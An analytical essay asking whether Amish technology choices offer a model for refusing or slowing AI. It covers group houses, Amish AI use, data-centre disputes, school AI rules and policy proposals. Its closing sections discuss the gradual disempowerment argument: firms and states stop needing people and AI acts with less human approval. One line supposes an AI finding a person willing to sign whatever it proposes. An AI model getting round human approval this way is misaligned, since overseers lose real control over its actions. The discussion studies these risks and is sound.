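Counting excommunications wouldn't show how free people are. Slate Star Codex observes that legal systems hardly ever use their punishments of last resort, because people who fear them give in first. Shunning may also be peaceful only because those who are shunned can leave for the rest of America. Another of Friedman's commenters called the rest of the country an "escape valve" for malcontents and argued that in an independent Amish country, the people shut out would have nothing to lose by turning violent.

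### A monastery, a bedtime and Dragon Army

Arnold's essay doesn't mention it, but one commenter said that morning chanting began at 4:40 at MAPLE, the monastery where Arnold's friends had stayed. Going to bed early plainly made sense there, so the limits on technology after nine only had to keep people from forgetting that.

Arnold's ten o'clock bedtime had no such support. His housemates played Minecraft until one or two in the morning, so staying up was still at level 1, while going to bed meant missing the party. Two commenters had done better with a one o'clock bedtime. One explained that they could stay out until midnight and still get home in time, and that work didn't start until ten. Their rule lasted because it rarely conflicted with what their friends did.

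The comments also describe a general method for cases where people prefer one option on reflection but keep choosing another, which is to add friction to the other until they stop. Someone who had put a small obstacle in the way of visiting Reddit reported wasting much less time there. But whoever sets up such an obstacle can usually remove it. A household that switches off its internet at ten still has mobile phones, and no minister will check on their use.

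Dragon Army, a group house in Berkeley, California, tried to supply the missing authority. Duncan Sabien ran it for six months in 2017 and 2018 and placed high demands on everyone. In *Dragon Army Retrospective*, Sabien (2018) gave the house a B- compared with an ordinary house of the same sort of people, a D- compared with its charter, and himself a D. A resident who commented on the retrospective thought the house did 10 to 30 percent better than the same group would have done without a clear structure, but was "basically a failure at the stated goals". These are participants' impressions, though they agree quite closely.

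Before the house opened, readers of the plan doubted that its commander could make a resident leave who was on the lease and paying rent. He could exclude a resident from the project, but that might matter little to someone with a life elsewhere in the city. An Amish bishop has more authority because members lose so much if they lose their place in the church, but this also makes it harder for them to escape a bad bishop.

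A commenter who helped to run LessWrong thought the real shortage was of leaders, since even one Dragon Army needed somebody with a coherent philosophy who would put a huge amount of time and money into it. Amish districts avoid this problem by drawing lots among ordinary members. One reader thought that almost any system works for fewer than a thousand people. Friedman replied that much smaller communes seem to fail unless they have a charismatic leader or a shared ideology, and gave the example of Oneida, a nineteenth-century American commune. The Amish have a shared faith, so they can choose a bishop by chance.

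## Does the example show that societies can refuse or slow AI?

Writers use the Amish to support quite different conclusions about AI. Some want to show that a person or a small group can live without it, and others that an institution, such as a university, could limit how its members use it. A few hope that a whole society, or all societies together, could slow its development. Each conclusion needs its own evidence, because a person who gives up AI, or a college that restricts it, has hardly any effect on what AI companies build.

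### Who draws on the Amish

Chad Whitacre, who had spent years looking for ways to fund open-source software, left the technology industry in 2026 and called AI "the last straw". *I Am Retiring from Tech to Live Offline* (Willison, 2026) quotes his typewritten letter. Whitacre, who lives in Pennsylvania, intends to be "AI Amish", by which he means "Not 1780, but 1980". This includes giving up the internet, but he will still drive a car and use electric lights.

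That sounds like the cut-off date that Arnold contrasted with the real Amish rule. But Whitacre had tried the technology first, using the coding agent Claude Code for more than twelve hours on each of three days. He felt intoxicated, and when he unplugged for a long weekend, it seemed to him that another "person" had been sharing his inner monologue. He keeps the car because it doesn't make him into something he hates, so he is judging it by its effects.

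The internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman asks in *The Amish approach to AI* (Prospect, 2024) whether his fellow academics could have an "Amish-inspired conversation" about what they want from AI and whether the changes are worth the drawbacks. He also asks whether scholars and writers have any hope of slowing these systems, and he leaves the question open.

Brian Boyd makes the fullest case in his 2024 New Atlantis essay, *Why We Need Amistics for AI*. "Amistics" comes from Neal Stephenson's 2015 novel *Seveneves*, where people in the far future use the word for a culture's choices about which technologies to use. In the novel every culture makes such choices, often without noticing, and the Amish stand out because they know they are choosing. Boyd thinks most AI ethics is mistaken about who should choose. Companies claim to speak for all humanity, and many of their critics claim to speak for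 the oppressed. He would rather leave the choice to communities that are small enough to share values and large enough to have some impact. For example, parents can resist a child's demand for a phone much more easily if the child's friends don't have phones either.

Boyd doesn't expect this to stop AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, wrote in Time in 2023 that going ahead would kill everyone, and concluded, "Shut it down." Boyd replies that nobody is in a legal position to do that, and that putting the problem this way keeps his own community from considering what it can do. He wants a complete ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but most of his essay is about communities deciding how to live with AI.

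Boyd credits Stephenson for the idea, and Zuckerman credits Kevin Kelly, whose tidy account of Amish trials doesn't fit the best-documented cases very well. Neither Boyd nor Zuckerman cites Arnold. Ems also recommends a collective approach to AI after her fieldwork in Indiana, but she doesn't claim that others could copy the Amish model in full. People could also look to other religious groups. According to Byron (2026), in *The Jewish Case Against AI*, Haredi (strictly Orthodox) rabbis regard AI as a threat to the entire social fabric.

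### What Amish people do about AI

Some Amish people already use AI. In *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (New York Magazine, 2026, reposted on QOSHE), Erik German describes the Wengerds, a family of early adopters. Their Old Order church in Holmes County, Ohio, forbids smartphones and social media but allows flip phones, e-bikes, solar electricity and internet access through a religious filter. Daniel Wengerd, a minister who helped make those decisions, used ChatGPT to help write a Valentine's note to his wife, who noticed at once that it didn't sound like him.

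Most uses are more mundane. In *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*, Dupré lists emails, contracts and spreadsheets, and notes that the men's digital life is almost entirely confined to work. John Wengerd, a 19-year-old who sells chickens, likes it that way because he can't lie in bed asking a chatbot questions. "When I go home, I'm riding a horse or feeding chickens," he told German.

The historian Marcus Yoder estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County are online, and that fewer than 10 percent of those have tried generative AI. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* calculates that this would be a couple of thousand people at most in a settlement of about 40,000, and notes that the estimate may not account for teenagers, some of whom have easier access to smartphones. These are one man's estimates, and even if they are right, the low number probably has more to do with older rules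 about computers and the internet than with any decision about AI. The Amish are therefore a poor example of people refusing AI, at least so far, and the argument has to rely on what they did about cars and telephones.

The Amish record carries over to AI only if four conditions hold. A group must be able to learn what the technology does in time to act on it, and to make its members keep to the decision. It must be able to get by without the technology. And going without must protect what the group values, whatever outsiders do.

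### Learning in time

The Amish gain time by watching what new devices do to their neighbours. The historian Dixie Dillon Lane doubts that families or communities can keep up with AI in this way. In *Magnifica Humanitas, Artificial Intelligence, and Amish Country* (Front Porch Republic, 2026), she complains of "too many decisions to make, with too little information", and expects that most people who try to judge every new product will give up.

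Lane proposes deciding about whole categories first. Once the Amish had refused to own or drive cars, they could work out when they might ride in one. Schools could likewise decide whether AI belongs in education at all and only then discuss exceptions. She welcomes *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical on AI that Pope Leo XIV issued in 2026, but thinks it skips this question by encouraging schools to catch up with technology.

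Deciding by category would save work, but the categories have to be the right ones. Lewis Wengerd, 21, needed to research an excavating machine for the concrete contractor who employs him, but he had no computer available and his church bans smartphones. Amish America reports that he called 1-800-CHATGPT on his flip phone and asked about the machine. A ban on smartphones can't keep out a service that works over an ordinary telephone call. The black-box phone, whose makers deliberately left out texting and the internet, could presumably reach it too. A district that wanted to exclude AI would need a rule that covers AI on any device.

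AI tools can also change faster than their effects appear. Zuckerman used to warn students that they could not trust ChatGPT for accuracy. Then he tried Google's NotebookLM, which answers from documents the user supplies, and gave it a long article from his laboratory about the size of YouTube. It gave footnoted answers, and when he asked whether snakes are amphibians, it replied that the documents were about social media. His old warning did not fit this tool. He now worried that students who rely on it may never learn to read and synthesise for themselves, an effect that may take years to see.

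A society that wanted to slow AI would also have few other societies to learn from. The Amish could see what decades of driving had done to other American towns, but no country has lived through decades of advanced AI.

### Making members comply

Members can hide a chatbot from their church even more easily than a smartphone, because a man talking to a chatbot on a flip phone looks as if he is talking to a supplier. Daniel Wengerd's wife caught him using one because she knew how he writes. A minister reading a member's business letters would seldom know the man's writing that well.

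Outside the Amish, more often nobody has the authority to make a rule. Whitacre has bound only himself and can change his mind whenever he likes. Zuckerman's academics belong to a profession with no bishop and no shunning. Boyd admits that many of the groups that need to decide about AI are not coherent enough to do so. He suspects that even the superintendent of a public school district answers to too many people to hold a clear view of what education is for. Boyd proposes rebuilding communities, which is sensible but slow. The same gap between the household and the nation had already troubled Arnold.

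### Affording to go without

Ian Wengerd, another of the cousins, owns a metal-fabrication company with about 30 staff. He told German "I'd have to shut my doors" if he had to do business with only a fax machine and voicemail. This is good evidence that a firm like his needs some digital tools, but it doesn't show that it needs AI.

Whitacre lost a career by abstaining, but a furniture maker whom Ems calls Daniel gave up less. Daniel did not use the internet or email, and his business contacts had gradually moved all their ordering online. He found a service called PcFreeMail, which lets people exchange emails through a fax machine or word processor. It is slower than what his competitors use, but it let him keep his customers without breaking his rule.

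The Amish have mostly got by despite the competition that worried Arnold, but their rivals still employ people, who need wages and sleep just as Amish workers do. If AI took over most of the rivals' work, the Amish might find it far harder to compete.

### Protection from other people's choices

The Amish kept most of the car's effects out of their community life by refusing it, even while everyone else drove. This worked only because the state left them alone, and the fight over Social Security shows that they could not take that for granted.

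In July 2026 the supervisors of Bedford Township, Pennsylvania, considered two proposals at one meeting. One would have restricted steel wheels and animal manure on township roads, and the other concerned data centres, which house the computers that AI requires. Amish America's *Trade The Amish For Data Centers* reports that the crowd overflowed, that everyone who spoke about the roads supported the Amish, and that the supervisors put off their vote. Nobody had yet applied to build a data centre in the township, but officials said they could not stop one because the state could take the land by eminent domain (compulsory purchase). One resident asked whether a data centre would end up on Amish land if the township pushed the Amish out. There was no sign that anyone planned this, but an Amish district that does not use AI could still lose farmland to a data centre.

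Other local governments have refused outright, with mixed results. In February 2026 the commissioners of Montour County, Pennsylvania, turned down a request to rezone hundreds of acres for data centres (Reuters, *Local regulators deny rezoning request for Pennsylvania data center development*, 2026). According to a report on LexisNexis, the site is among farmland and dirt roads that the local Amish use heavily. Kearney (2026) quotes analysts who expected the companies either to try harder in the county or to build elsewhere in the state. In Saline Township, Michigan, construction of an OpenAI-Oracle data centre began weeks after the township voted the plans down (Goldman, *A Michigan farm town voted down plans*, 2026).

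Many refusals together may do more. Kearney notes that Microsoft and Meta had both retreated from projects after local opposition. Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, reports that by August the opposition had disrupted the plans of the world's richest companies and changed the midterm elections. This opposition adds friction to building AI, and it comes closer to slowing development than anything the Amish have done. It is hard to say how much it slows development, since a company that loses one site can look for another.

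For the gravest risks, abstaining offers no protection at all. If Yudkowsky is right, AI would kill the Amish along with everyone else.

### When nobody needs the abstainers

Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people could lose control of their future even if every AI did exactly what its user asked. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he discusses a paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues. They begin by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these systems need people to run. People vote and choose what to buy, but they also do the work, and rulers know they depend on that work.

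If AI can do the work better, every firm and government office gains by involving fewer people, and those that resist lose out to the rest. Companies that grow rich on AI can use their money to win over governments and the public. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens, and all of this can happen without the AIs revolting or conspiring.

Mowshowitz thinks the danger is, if anything, greater than the paper suggests. He expects people to let AI systems act more and more on their own, because approving every step slows an owner down. Anyone who wants to stay in charge therefore loses, first in the market and then in the competition for resources.

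Kulveit and his colleagues list cultural norms in favour of human agency among the possible remedies. This remedy is the most like the Amish one, but Mowshowitz doubts that it would hold, because "those norms only apply to humans" and face "very steep incentive gradients", meaning that breaking them brings large rewards. He thinks they could last only if people could see who was breaking them and had real power to punish violations. An Amish district is small enough that its members can often see violations, and it can punish them by shunning. It can't do either with a company in another country, let alone with an AI that the company has told to make as much money as possible.

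The survival of the Amish is some evidence against the idea that less efficient groups must disappear. They needed only enough income to live by their own rules, not to outcompete their neighbours, and their numbers have grown enormously. But they earned that income by selling human work to outsiders, and they need to buy more land for every generation. If AI made human work nearly worthless, buyers with AI profits could outbid them for every farm. Amish history can't show whether that will happen, because outsiders have needed human workers throughout it.

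The economist Tyler Cowen is not convinced by the paper. He asks when humans were ever in control, and expects rival AIs to keep checking one another rather than unite against people. Mowshowitz replies that the argument never assumed they would unite. He says people did not need to control the whole system as long as it depended on decisions they made for their own benefit. His reply answers Cowen's point about collusion well, but it doesn't show how quickly or completely firms and governments would stop needing people.

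### Rules that bind competitors too

Arnold's example of Sunday closing depends on a rule that binds every shop. In September 2026, the New York City and Los Angeles school districts announced similar rules restricting students' use of generative AI, Education Week reported.

These rules are close to what Lane recommends, since the districts decide about a category before considering particular products. They also ease competition between classmates. If the others obey, a student who writes her own essay need not worry about being outdone by a chatbot. But the rules are hard to enforce because teachers can't see what students do at home, and she may later have to compete with students from places that allowed AI.

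The restrictions do show that large secular institutions are willing to refuse a popular technology. It is too early to tell whether students will comply or learn more as a result. The restrictions show very little about slowing AI, because they apply to children and leave the companies free to build whatever they like. If many more districts followed, the companies might lose some customers, but school boards would still have no say over research.

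Slowing AI development would take rules for developers, and some people think such rules are hopeless. Mechanize, a company that wants to speed up the automation of work, has argued that the automation of all jobs is inevitable. Kulveit rejects this as extreme technological determinism. He grants that humanity is not very coordinated now, but he thinks it is becoming more so, and that a civilisation acting intentionally could choose its path through the possible technologies. In practice, he expects a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who make human labour worthless. Kulveit argues that refusal is possible but doesn't say how likely it is. He and his co-authors concede that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

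History has examples on both sides. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad anyway. China kept silk-making from spreading westward for centuries, although foreigners had good reason to want the secret. The world has fewer nuclear weapons than it did at the height of the Cold War. Human cloning has been feasible for about a generation, and nobody has developed it. Mechanize answers that one generation is too short a time to learn much about technologies that give a large and immediate advantage. But a generation's delay would be a great success for people who want time to make AI safe.

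Boyd's essay contains two proposals of this kind, though he presents them as part of Amistics. The first is a compromise from Paul Scharre, an expert on AI weapons, under which states could let AI target tanks and aircraft but not people. Scharre sees a precedent in the international restrictions on chemical weapons. The second draws on an argument by the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson that the American tax code favours automation because it taxes payrolls but not investment in software and robots. Taxing the two more equally would affect every employer in the country at once, so a firm that kept its workers would not be at a disadvantage against its domestic rivals.

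Mowshowitz supports taxing AI revenue past some point but expects the tax to be hard to enforce, since firms could disguise AI income as human income. Rules requiring a human to approve decisions would be expensive and would give an advantage to firms in countries without such rules. An AI might also find a person willing to sign whatever it proposes.

He nevertheless thinks that preventing people from using AI is a "way harder problem" than pausing its development. If he is right, the Amish are a model for the harder problem, because they regulate use, which requires a rule and a way to enforce it in every community. A limit on development would have to bind far fewer parties, though these include some of the richest companies and most powerful states.
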